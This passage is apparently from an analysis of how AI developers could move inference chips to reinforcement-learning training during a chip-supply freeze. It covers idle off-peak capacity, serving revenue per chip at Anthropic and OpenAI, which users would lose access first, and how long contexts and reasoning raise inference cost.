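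Chips from different makers are harder to combine in one training run because each kind needs its own software. Even moving between two generations of Nvidia chips can cause problems. When Reflection moved to the newer Blackwell chips, its engineers found an error in code its model relied on, and they changed one of the model's internal dimensions from 256 to 128 to avoid it. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and these chips come from three makers. It would probably do better to pretrain on one kind and use the others to serve users.

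Weak links between racks may be less common than expected, at least in new data centres. Reflection used the same racks, with the same links between them, for training and for its main inference capacity. The serving cluster that Gao and colleagues used in their tests also had 400-gigabit links between its machines. Networks are more likely to be too slow for training at older sites and at sites built only for serving, where a company can save money on the network.

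Some chips are good only for inference. A designer can get more answers from the same silicon by leaving out memory and precision that training needs. There seems to be no reliable public count of them. These chips could not help with pretraining directly, but they could take over users' requests from chips that can train, much as Huawei's chips do in China.

Contracts also limit what a developer can do with rented chips. Anthropic's lease with SpaceX, for example, has a 90-day notice period, which is no longer than a typical large run. Cloud companies also rent out spare chips at up to 90 percent off, but can take them back at any moment (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *RLBoost*). A pretraining run on such chips would have to stop and restart repeatedly.

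### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, only a minority of the chips have to work closely together. They hold the current version of the model and update its weights. The others download a copy of the model and use it to produce rollouts, which are attempts at a task. Rollouts don't depend on one another, so each small group of these chips can work alone, as it does when serving users.

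Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GB300s for around four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. For every chip that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran inference. At its largest, the system had 1,920 training chips and 8,576 inference chips, so 82 percent of the chips did the kind of work that chips do when they serve users.

Reinforcement learning also took more chip time than pretraining, about 294,000 chip-days compared with about 135,000 (6,144 chips for 21.9 days). At the 82 percent share, rollouts took up about 56 percent of the chip time in the two stages together. Beam is a modest model by frontier standards, and its pretraining took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that devotes more of its chip time to pretraining would have a lower share for rollouts, but if other developers' runs are at all like this one, serving chips could do a large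 part of the work.

Rollouts also need much less network bandwidth. The inference chips send back mostly text, which is tiny compared with corrections to a trillion weights, but they must keep fetching new versions of the model. Gao and colleagues found that each round of reinforcement learning changed fewer than 5 percent of the weights, so their system sends only the ones that changed. For a 32-billion-parameter model, an update took 21 seconds over a 200-gigabit link and 89 seconds over a 1-gigabit link. Sending all the weights over the slower link would have taken nearly ten minutes.

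The inference chips don't have to wait for the latest version of the model. Epoch AI notes that developers often accept rollouts from a model two to five updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way over the internet, and the inference network used four times as much compute as the training computers. But training on old rollouts can become unstable, which is why *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids them.

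Chip failures also do less damage in inference than in training. When a training chip failed, Reflection had to restart the job from a saved state, but when an inference chip failed, it could usually repair that chip's group while the rest of the job continued. This made a big difference because about 80 percent of the job's chips were running inference.

More chips don't always make rollouts proportionally faster, because a few attempts take far longer than the rest. In tests by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30 percent of the time, and adding GPUs cut a round of rollouts only from 607 to 435 seconds. A developer can get around this by starting more attempts at once or by training on finished attempts while the slow ones continue. Agents that write and test software also need ordinary computers, without AI chips, to run it on. Reflection used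 more than 20 clusters of these computers, and a developer that wanted many times more rollouts would need more.

With Beam's proportions, a reinforcement-learning run on OpenAI's whole end-2025 fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents would use about 310,000 for training, roughly the size of the largest single data centre at the time. The other 1.4 million could produce rollouts at their existing sites. The tenfold larger run is therefore at least physically plausible if most of it is reinforcement learning, but not if it is ordinary pretraining, which would have to span about six of the largest sites.

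### Borrowing chips between requests

A developer can use the chips that serve users for rollouts when traffic is low and return them to serving when it rises. Several research groups have built systems that do some version of this.

Wu and colleagues' RLBoost uses cheap cloud chips that the provider can reclaim. Training stays on a fixed cluster, while the reclaimable chips generate rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks) and pass on each token as they produce it. If the provider takes a chip back, another can continue the rollout from the last token. On models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, this made training 1.5 to 2 times faster and gave 28 to 49 percent more training for the same money.

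ROSE runs rollouts on chips while they are serving users. Each chip keeps both the model serving users and the model being trained ready. User requests always come first, and the system pauses the rollouts or takes back their memory when traffic jumps. Gao and colleagues measured 1.3 to 3.3 times the training throughput of systems with a fixed number of chips, and at least 99 percent of replies to users met each time limit.

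Those gains come mostly from having more chips. In the larger test, ROSE could borrow up to 64 serving GPUs on top of its 48 dedicated ones, while the comparison system had only the 48. Throughput rose by about 46 percent with one common training method and more than tripled with another, which discards uninformative attempts and so needs many more rollouts. The extra chips were serving users throughout, which is what matters for a fixed stock.

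Switching chips back and forth by unloading one model and loading the other worked much worse than Gao and colleagues' method. With switching, the slowest 1 percent of users on the smaller model waited at least 1.2 seconds for the first token, above the limit of 0.5 seconds. Without any rollouts, the slowest 1 percent waited at least about 0.3 seconds. Traffic can jump within a second, but loading a model takes tens of seconds.

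The tests were also small, with models of at most 32 billion parameters and a cluster of 112 GPUs. A frontier model leaves much less memory for a second model, because long answers need a lot of it. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a visiting model of 373 gigabytes would take up a third of the memory on an eight-chip server.

The Chinese company Ant Group built a system that lets only one model use the chips at a time but switches between models much faster. It keeps the idle model's weights in the server's ordinary memory. For GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, the system frees the chips in about a second and can restore the model in about four, compared with more than four minutes from a cold start. In a four-hour test, pausing the borrowing model's requests instead of cancelling them let that model produce 22 percent more output with the same chip time.

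When the available chips keep changing, a job's speed depends heavily on how it is set up. Phung and Thain (2025) took an inference job that needed 11.4 hours on one dedicated GPU and ran it on whatever GPUs were free in a shared cluster. When the machines kept the model and its software ready for reuse, the job took 13 minutes. With a careless set-up, it took 1.6 days, longer than on the single GPU.

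TIDE moves chips between rollouts and training within a single reinforcement-learning job. Chips that finish their attempts early start calculating corrections while the slowest attempts continue on other chips. Jacob and colleagues made training up to 1.36 times faster this way on machines with four to eight GPUs. This is evidence that a developer can get more from chips already assigned to training, and that the same chip can do both rollouts and training within minutes, but the tests did not involve user traffic.

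### How much capacity is idle off-peak

DeepSeek already moves chips this way every day. It serves users from all its available machines during the day and gives some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its two main models used 278 machines at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800 GPUs, according to a company statement reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. If DeepSeek had kept the peak number on serving all day, it would have used 9,840 more GPU-hours, or 18 percent of the resulting total.

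Traffic at other companies seems to vary more. In a 24-hour record from Microsoft that Gao and colleagues used, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. A provider with just enough chips for that minute would use 59 percent of them on average. Within one five-minute stretch, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average number of requests for that stretch, so some spare chips have to be available almost instantly.

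Shi and colleagues examined a week of requests to less popular models, which ran on 1,100 Nvidia H20 cards. They estimate that the owner could have lent out 38 percent of the GPU time while keeping replies acceptably fast. This estimate is an upper limit, because it assumes a borrower who can always use the chips and ignores how models are spread across machines. It also depends on fast switching, since less than 8 percent of the time would have been available if the original model took four minutes to return. Half the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but periods of more than an hour made up 59 percent of the idle time, so most of the gain would come from quiet hours rather than from gaps between requests.

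Popular models are probably busier than these. But the 1,100 cards exclude about 3,000 others on the same platform that had no real traffic. The company kept those running for tests or in case it needed to return to an older model.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 serving chips and always keeps 10,000 of them spare for repairs and sudden bursts. The other 90,000 are just enough for the busiest time of day. The table shows how many chip-hours the developer could use for rollouts without refusing a request, first with DeepSeek's daily pattern and then with Microsoft's. The last two rows subtract a fifth, about the loss in the Ant Group data, for handovers and for idle periods that the developer can't use without slowing replies.

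| | DeepSeek's pattern | Microsoft's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic relative to average | 1.23 | 1.7 |
| Chips serving users, on average | 73,400 | 52,900 |
| Chips free, on average | 16,600 | 37,100 |
| Free chip-hours per day | 398,000 | 889,000 |
| Usable chip-hours per day | 319,000 | 712,000 |
| Equivalent in chips working all day | 13,300 | 29,600 |

The developer would gain the equivalent of 13 to 30 percent of its serving chips. For the half of OpenAI's fleet that served users at the end of 2025, that is 113,000 to 252,000 H100-equivalents. Adding them to an equally large R&D pool would expand it by 13 to 30 percent, which is only one or two months of past growth in training runs.

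Serving chips that are free in quiet hours would matter more to a single reinforcement-learning run. Beam's inference chips were equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, and the chips OpenAI had free in quiet hours could have supplied roughly 6 to 13 times that much compute for rollouts. The developer would also need a suitable training cluster, and the same chips would produce fewer rollouts for a frontier model than they did for Beam.

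These figures assume that the developer isn't already using its spare chips during quiet hours. DeepSeek was, and others may be. Demand would also vary less over the day for a company with customers on every continent than in either example, and agents that work overnight for their users reduce the variation further.

Developers already sell some of the idle time through batch requests, which are usually discounted and can be processed when traffic is low because the customers can wait minutes or hours. No leading developer seems to publish how much of its capacity these requests fill. DeepSeek had begun offering night-time discounts by the time it released its figures, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), so its 18 percent was idle even with the discounts, though customers had had little time to adjust. Ant Group ran batch jobs on separate chips, so its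 38 percent is what was available before any batch work, and batch jobs and rollouts would have to share it.

In a freeze, idle time would probably shrink as demand grew. A developer that couldn't add chips for its busiest hours would have good reason to charge more during the day and offer larger discounts at night. Once paying customers filled the quiet hours, running rollouts then would also mean giving up revenue, although less per chip-hour than at the peak.

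## What it costs to take chips from users, and how reasoning models raise that cost

Once a developer has filled its chips' idle hours with training work, any further chip it takes from users costs it revenue. No leading developer publishes what a serving chip earns, but the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI allow a rough estimate. This estimate is an average over all users, and the first chips a developer took would probably cost it less than the average.

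### What a dollar of serving compute earns

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended prospectus described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That is $1.71 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute and infrastructure.

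That ratio also includes the chips that researchers used, which earned nothing during the quarter. If half the compute served users, each dollar of serving compute earned $3.42. Anthropic's published allocation can't replace that guess because it covers only R&D compute. Downing's more useful estimate, based on the prospectus, is that serving made up less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026. If that was still true in the third quarter, each dollar of serving compute earned more than $5.

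The best figures on OpenAI are for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts obtained by a journalist that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. OpenAI paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. This is roughly consistent with the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

OpenAI's figures for 2026 are projections. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the company's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in late August. Its figures imply a rate of about $21 billion at the start of the year, so steady growth would bring in roughly $36 billion over 2026. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year at about $50 billion.

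| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per compute dollar | Share serving users | Revenue per serving dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.54 | 26% | $2.06 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 | about half | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | $36 billion | $50 billion | $0.72 | half (assumed) | $1.44 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 | 40% | $1.67 |
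| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.83 | under a third | over $5.40 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | a third to a half (assumed) | $3.42 to $5.14 |

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's inference spending in 2025 is probably too high. Anthropic therefore probably earned more than $1.67 for each dollar it spent serving users that year, and the increase in that ratio in 2026 was probably smaller than it looks.

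The prospectus is a better guide to the return in 2026 than an earlier estimate from PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies for investors. PitchBook calculated a gross margin of about 44 percent for Anthropic's second quarter, which implies a much lower return. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that margin would mean Anthropic spent $6.5 billion on serving its customers, but its entire compute bill for the quarter, including research, was $5.6 billion. Some of the cost of serving customers isn't compute, but it is hard to see how that could explain the difference.

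If an H100-equivalent hour cost $2 to $3, the figure used earlier for Anthropic's fleet, Anthropic took in about $7 to $15 an hour per serving chip on average. OpenAI took in about $3 to $5. Free users probably explain much of the difference. If all of OpenAI's roughly one billion users paid for the $20 monthly plan, its revenue would be $240 billion a year, six times its rate in August, so most of them must pay much less or nothing.

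Spending on compute is also an imprecise measure of how many chips a company uses, because prices vary by contract. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which the prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was twice the long-term price, all the compute Anthropic used that quarter would have cost $7.4 billion at long-term prices, and it would have earned $2.29 per dollar of compute instead of $1.71. The fall from $2.06 in the second quarter therefore doesn't show that its chips became less productive.

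These averages also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $6.8 billion a month, up from $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter.

### Why the first chips cost less than the average

A developer would start by taking chips from the users who earn it the least, so it would at first lose less revenue per dollar of compute than its average. Anthropic's expansion gives a rough idea of how much less that could be. Between the second and third quarters, its compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, or $1.26 for each additional dollar of compute, compared with an average of $2.06 in the second quarter. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according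 to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have risen by $1.40 for each additional dollar of compute.

This comparison is weak evidence, because some of the new chips went to research and some of the new revenue would have come anyway. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives almost $3 per additional dollar. But the third quarter is closer to the situation that matters here, because Anthropic was paying a premium for extra capacity. Largely because of that premium, its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. It must have expected the extra chips to be worth at least what it paid for them, whether they served customers or researchers.

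The rental market therefore sets an approximate floor on the cost of taking a chip from users. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic worked out at roughly $3 per H100-equivalent hour, and its lease to Google at about $4.50. If a developer could rent out a chip at those prices, using it for training costs at least that much, even if the chip has been serving people who pay nothing. The floor doesn't apply if the developer's contract forbids subletting, or if every developer tried to rent out chips at once, which would lower the price.

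A queue of paying customers has a similar effect. Suppose a chip serving free users brings in 50 cents an hour while a business is waiting to pay $8 an hour for it. Moving the chip to training reduces current revenue by 50 cents an hour, but the opportunity cost is $8 an hour. A developer that keeps serving the free users must expect them to be worth at least $8 an hour, for instance because many of them will subscribe later. OpenAI appears to make this kind of judgement on a large scale, since its average serving chip earns about what it would rent for.

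Suppose a developer moves 100,000 H100-equivalents from serving users to a training run for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. At market rents of $3 to $4.50 per chip-hour, that time is worth $650 million to $970 million. At Anthropic's average serving revenue per chip-hour, the developer would lose $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. The rental estimate is probably the better guide for a small cut in serving, and the revenue estimate for a large one.

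If the developer took every serving chip, it would lose all its revenue, so the average would be exact. Anthropic would lose about $17 billion at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI would lose around $10 billion at the August rate, and in return it could double a training run that already used all its R&D chips.

### Making up the loss with higher prices

A developer that serves fewer requests can charge more for each. Whether this makes up for the loss depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity e stays constant, a developer that reduces its serving capacity to a fraction q of what it was, and raises prices until demand fits, ends up with this revenue:

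new revenue = old revenue × q^(1 − 1/e)

If the developer cuts serving by 10 percent (q = 0.9) and the elasticity is 4, it can raise its price by only 2.7 percent, and revenue falls by 7.6 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by 5.4 percent and revenue falls by 5.1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the price rises by 11 percent and revenue stays the same.

The elasticity depends on what rivals are doing. If a single developer moves chips to training while others still have capacity to sell, its customers can switch, so it faces a high elasticity. Anthropic cut prices in the same quarter that it was paying extra for chips, which suggests that competitors limited what it could charge. In a freeze, those competitors would have no spare capacity either. Even in April 2026, when chips were still arriving, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that the industry was not buying enough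 compute to meet full demand. If all the leading developers cut their serving at once, each could raise its prices much further than if it cut alone.

Usage limits are a sign that a developer is charging less than customers would pay. A developer that already turns requests away can raise its price somewhat without leaving chips idle, so it could recover part of the revenue it loses when it first moves chips from users to training. But it could have collected that money by raising its price without moving any chips. Strictly, the opportunity cost should be measured by what the chips could earn from users at the higher price.

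### Losses that last longer than the training run

Some customers have contracts that guarantee capacity or quality of service, and some pay for capacity in advance. A developer that takes chips from these customers may owe refunds or compensation, and it risks its reputation with its largest customers. The public accounts don't show how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's capacity is promised this way, though the contractual discounts in Anthropic's filing show that some customers negotiate their own terms.

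About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. A $10 million customer brings in as much revenue as about 42,000 subscribers on a $20-a-month plan.

Those customers had also been increasing their spending quickly. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as paying nothing. Anthropic's was about 900 percent, so for every dollar customers spent in September 2025, the same group was spending about nine dollars a year later. A developer that drove such a customer away in the first month would have lost far more than one month's revenue.

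A developer that stops serving customers can lose more revenue from those who never return than from the interruption itself. Suppose it stops serving a group of businesses for three months, and a fourth of them leave for good when they would otherwise have stayed for another two years. The developer loses one quarter's revenue from the whole group and then eight quarters' revenue from a fourth of it, which adds up to three times the immediate loss. This is a realistic concern because, as Kahn points out, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

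However, that calculation assumes that nobody replaces the departed customers, which is reasonable when chips are plentiful and customers are scarce. With a fixed stock of chips and a queue of people willing to pay, the developer could sell the capacity to someone else when the training run ended. It would lose only the difference between what the old and new customers paid, plus the cost of bringing in the new ones. Its remaining customers also couldn't increase their use ninefold without more chips, so past retention figures exaggerate what a lost customer would have spent during a freeze. Losing customers would hurt a developer most if it cut its service alone, or if the freeze was short and rivals could soon expand again.

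### Who would lose access first

The table compares the revenue lost by taking the first chips from users with the average revenue per chip, for a hypothetical developer with 100,000 serving chips. The number of chips and the revenue for each group are invented, but the average of $7.40 per chip per hour is close to the lower estimate for Anthropic.

| Users, from first cut to last | Chips | Revenue per chip-hour | Revenue per hour | Revenue lost if this group and all above it go |
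|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 30,000 | $0.50 | $15,000 | 2% |
| Flat-rate subscribers | 20,000 | $4 | $80,000 | 13% |
| Batch requests | 10,000 | $7 | $70,000 | 22% |
| Businesses that pay per token | 25,000 | $14 | $350,000 | 70% |
| Businesses with guaranteed capacity | 15,000 | $15 | $225,000 | 100% |

In this example, the developer could move half of its serving chips to training and lose only 13 percent of its immediate revenue. Moving the other half would cost nearly seven times as much. A developer with few free users would lose substantial revenue much sooner, because its revenue would be spread more evenly across its serving chips.

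The developer could first move free users to a smaller model, and it would probably not cut them off altogether. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that everyday users will be moved to smaller models as large ones become more expensive. If the smaller model took a quarter of the chip time per request, the developer could take back three quarters of the chips serving free users and still answer everyone. It would be more cautious about this switch if free users saw advertisements or often became subscribers.

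The heaviest users are the obvious subscribers to take chips from first. Some Apple engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, or $6,000 over 20 working days. If someone on a $200 monthly plan could use that much, the provider would earn a thirtieth of what it would earn for the same work at per-token prices. Usage limits prevent most such cases.

On a busy afternoon, a developer would postpone batch requests before any others. Over a 90-day run, though, it would have to refuse the work rather than delay it, and would lose what those customers pay. The table therefore places batch requests after free users and flat-rate subscribers.

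Businesses that pay per token would mostly lose access through higher prices. Those with the least valuable tasks would leave or switch to a smaller model. The developer would cut guaranteed capacity last. This fits how OpenAI and Anthropic rationed chips in past shortages.

A developer could also choose which chips to take. Anthropic has software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies, according to Forlini. Such a system would let a developer move users to the chips that serve them best and release the others for training. Giving up older chips would usually reduce serving capacity the least. Growth rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that each H100-equivalent of new hardware added about 2.25 times as much agentic capacity as one already in the stock, if the older chips' performance did not change. But old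 chips are often less suitable for pretraining, so releasing them works better for a training run that consists mostly of rollouts.

### How a request uses a chip

The number of users a chip can serve depends on how much computation their requests require. For each request, a model first processes all the input tokens at once, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode.

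Epoch AI modelled both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In the basic case, each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

Prefill is mostly limited by arithmetic. Each input token needs the usual two operations per active parameter, plus more for attention, which compares the token with those before it. Reading an 8,000-token input takes about a millisecond of the rack's time at its peak speed.

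Decode is mostly limited by how fast the chips can move data out of memory. To write a token, the rack has to read the model's weights (500 gigabytes in 4-bit form), which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The same reading can produce one token for each of many users, so serving only a few users at a time wastes most of the rack's capacity.

For each request, the rack also has to store a record of the tokens it has already processed, called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. At 8,000 tokens, each request's cache takes up about 280 megabytes. The rack has to read each cache separately, while it can read the weights once for all the requests it is serving together.

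Epoch AI's formula combines these costs and assumes that the rack can read input for some users while it writes output for others. For B open requests, the time to finish them all is whichever of these is longer:

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 open requests. Below that number, the rack has spare computing capacity, and a developer can free chips by putting more users on fewer racks. Suppose two racks have 400 open requests each, and each rack needs about 1,069 milliseconds to finish them. If the developer puts all 800 on one rack, they take 1,269 milliseconds. Replies take 19 percent longer, and the developer can use the other rack for training. This is another reason why taking the first chips may affect users so little. Above 870 requests, adding users slows everyone down without increasing the rack's total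 output.

Real racks are slower than these figures. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of a nearly identical Kimi model and estimated that chips reach about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. With those lower speeds and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token, its estimate for one rack fell from more than 600,000 output tokens a second to about 400,000. The figures also include speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so the rack reads the weights less often.

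### Long inputs and long reasoning

A typical chatbot request is short, but a coding agent sends the model files, test results and a record of its earlier steps. Epoch AI cites data in which the average request had about 6,000 input tokens, compared with about 25,000 for agentic coding. Some coding sessions run to several hundred thousand tokens.

Epoch AI applied its model to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The last column is the output multiplied by the number of input tokens per output token.

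| Input per request | Output per request | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

From the first row to the last, the input becomes 16 times longer, but output falls by a factor of 40. At 25,000 tokens, the chips still read almost as many input tokens per second as in the first row, so output falls roughly in proportion to input length. At 128,000 tokens, they read fewer than half as many. Much of this slowdown comes from attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

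Long inputs also use up a rack's spare arithmetic capacity sooner, at about 130 simultaneous requests of 25,000 tokens each instead of 870 shorter ones. A developer whose customers mainly run agents can therefore free fewer chips by moving users onto fewer racks.

Long requests also take up much more memory. At the same rate per token, the cache for a 128,000-token request would be about 4.5 gigabytes. With the weights loaded, a GB200 rack would have space for about 2,900 of those requests, compared with 46,000 of the short ones. An agent may keep its space while it waits for a test to finish, unless the developer moves the cache to slower memory. It therefore makes sense to count agents by memory. A study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents running efficient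 open models.

The fortyfold drop is probably too large for a typical agent. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent usually resends most of the same text with a few additions. If the developer has kept the cache from the previous step, the model only has to process the additions. In a separate estimate of coding costs, Epoch AI assumed that customers paid the lower price for cached text on 80 percent of their input. With that much reuse, prefill would take far less arithmetic, though the model would still have to compare new tokens with all the old ones, and the developer would have to store the cache between steps. Kimi K2.6 also compresses its cache, which saves memory but takes more arithmetic. Developers of closed models may balance memory and arithmetic differently.

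Reasoning, by contrast, mainly makes the output longer. Suppose a model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 10,000 instead of 1,000. By the formula above, reading still takes about 1 millisecond of rack time per request, but writing goes from 0.5 to at least 5 milliseconds, so the whole request takes at least four times as much chip time. It could take closer to ten times as much if memory is the bottleneck, because the rack must read a growing cache for each new token.

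Agents combine both effects and repeat them many times. An agent that makes 50 requests, each with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would need about 170 times as much chip time as one short chat, based on the figures in the table. Caching would reduce this, but the task could still easily take as much capacity as dozens of ordinary conversations.

### More chips per task and more revenue per chip

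It is tempting to conclude that reasoning makes every chip more expensive to take from users. But needing more chips for a task doesn't by itself make each chip more valuable:

revenue per chip-hour = revenue per task ÷ chip-hours per task

Suppose a chat takes a thousandth of a chip-hour and earns 0.8 cents, or $8 per chip-hour. An agent's task takes a tenth of a chip-hour. If the customer pays 80 cents for the task, the chip still earns $8 an hour, so moving it to training costs the developer no more than it would if the chip were serving chats. If the task saves an engineer an hour of work and the customer pays $2.40, the chip earns $24 an hour, and moving it to training costs the developer three times as much.

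Using more chip time per task raises the cost of taking chips from users indirectly, by making chips scarcer. A developer with 100 chips and enough chat to fill 60 of them can use one of the other 40 for training at almost no cost. If its users switch to tasks that take twice as much chip time, all 100 chips are busy and some customers have to wait. Each busy chip still earns $8 an hour, but the developer now loses that revenue when it moves one to training.

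There is good evidence for the first effect, more chip time per task. The effect follows from how models work, and Epoch AI checked its formula against real machines, though only for one family of open models. Whether this had made chips scarce by the end of 2025 depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI estimated that Google was producing about 130 million output tokens a second across its products, a tiny fraction of what the Blackwell chips could deliver with short inputs. But if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second, even if none were used for training.

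The second effect, more revenue per chip, is harder to establish, and longer requests can reduce that revenue. At 128,000 input tokens, the chips in the table process 60 percent fewer input tokens per second than at 8,000, and generate 97.5 percent fewer output tokens. At fixed prices per token, each chip would earn at least 60 percent less. To earn as much as before, a developer would have to charge more for long inputs or reuse a lot of cached text. Flat-rate subscribers who turn on long reasoning also reduce revenue per chip. Developers have kept their main subscription prices about the same but added more expensive tiers for heavy users.

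Comparing model prices gives a rough idea of how the two effects combine. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of the price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer charges close to what its service costs. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run per token, and more chip time would explain most of the price difference. But each dollar of compute serving GPT-5.5 would still bring in twice as much revenue, so OpenAI would lose twice as much by taking a chip away from users.

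Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that revenue per chip has risen. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.66 in 2025 to $1.83 in the first half of 2026, while the rental price of chips was also rising. The accounts don't show how much each of several possible causes contributed. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to set off a surge in revenue around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, which would mean customers were paying for more valuable work. Anthropic had also ordered too few chips to meet demand, so its chips were probably busier, and better software may have let each chip serve more people.

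OpenAI's revenue per compute dollar hasn't shown the same increase, although it also sells reasoning models and coding agents. It was $0.80 in 2025 and is likely to be a little lower in 2026. OpenAI may have bought more capacity ahead of demand, or used more of its chips for research and free users. Reasoning models and agents don't always raise what a developer earns from an average chip. They seem to do so when businesses pay for valuable work and the developer is short of capacity, and a freeze would make such shortages much more common.

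Revenue could also keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving. You and Bye expect this because many people and companies have yet to adopt what existing models can do. A developer that started a large training run several months into a freeze might therefore give up more revenue per chip than one that started immediately.

Long contexts also increase the compute needed for training. Generating a rollout involves the same prefill, decoding and caching as answering a user, so a model learning to carry out long tasks produces fewer attempts per chip. A developer that takes 100,000 chips from users to train a better coding agent gives up some of its most valuable serving capacity, and gets far fewer rollouts from those chips than if it were training a model to answer short questions.

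## Whether demand or efficiency would grow faster once the stock is fixed

Taking chips from users would become harder or easier over time after deliveries stopped. Customers would want more output each month, but better software and smaller models would let each chip produce more. Serving would take chips from research if demand grew faster than output per chip, and free chips for research if output per chip grew faster.

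Let d be the factor by which demand at current prices grows in a year, and e the factor by which output per chip grows. (Here e stands for efficiency, not for elasticity as in the earlier revenue formula.) A developer that keeps its prices the same then needs:

serving chips after t years = serving chips now × (d/e)^t

If d is 10 and e is 3, the developer needs 3.3 times as many serving chips each year. If it starts with half its fleet on serving, it would need the whole fleet when (10/3)^t reaches 2, after about seven months. If d is 3 and e is 4, the developer needs three quarters as many serving chips each year. Serving would fall from 50 percent of the fleet to 37.5 percent after one year and 28 percent after two, and the developer could move the rest to training without refusing any requests.

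Chips that companies had bought but not yet installed would delay a squeeze slightly. At the end of 2025, that backlog could have raised the running stock by between a quarter and two thirds. With d at 10 and e at 3, this would delay the squeeze by two to five months.

### How fast demand is growing

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing around tenfold a year, based mainly on two token counts that had each been growing at about that rate. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

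These figures cover only what providers served, so they leave out requests blocked by usage limits. They also combine small and large models, and a token in one of Google's search summaries may need far less computation than a token from a coding agent. Prices also fell. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch, so some of the growth came from customers responding to lower prices. Epoch AI itself warns that the mix of models is unknown and that prices changed.

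The mix is also shifting towards longer requests. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added realistic coding-agent traffic to its public test of AI chips, which had used single requests of fixed length. If agents make up more of the traffic, the average request needs more chip time, though cached text offsets part of the increase. Growth in token counts could therefore overstate or understate growth in the number of chips needed.

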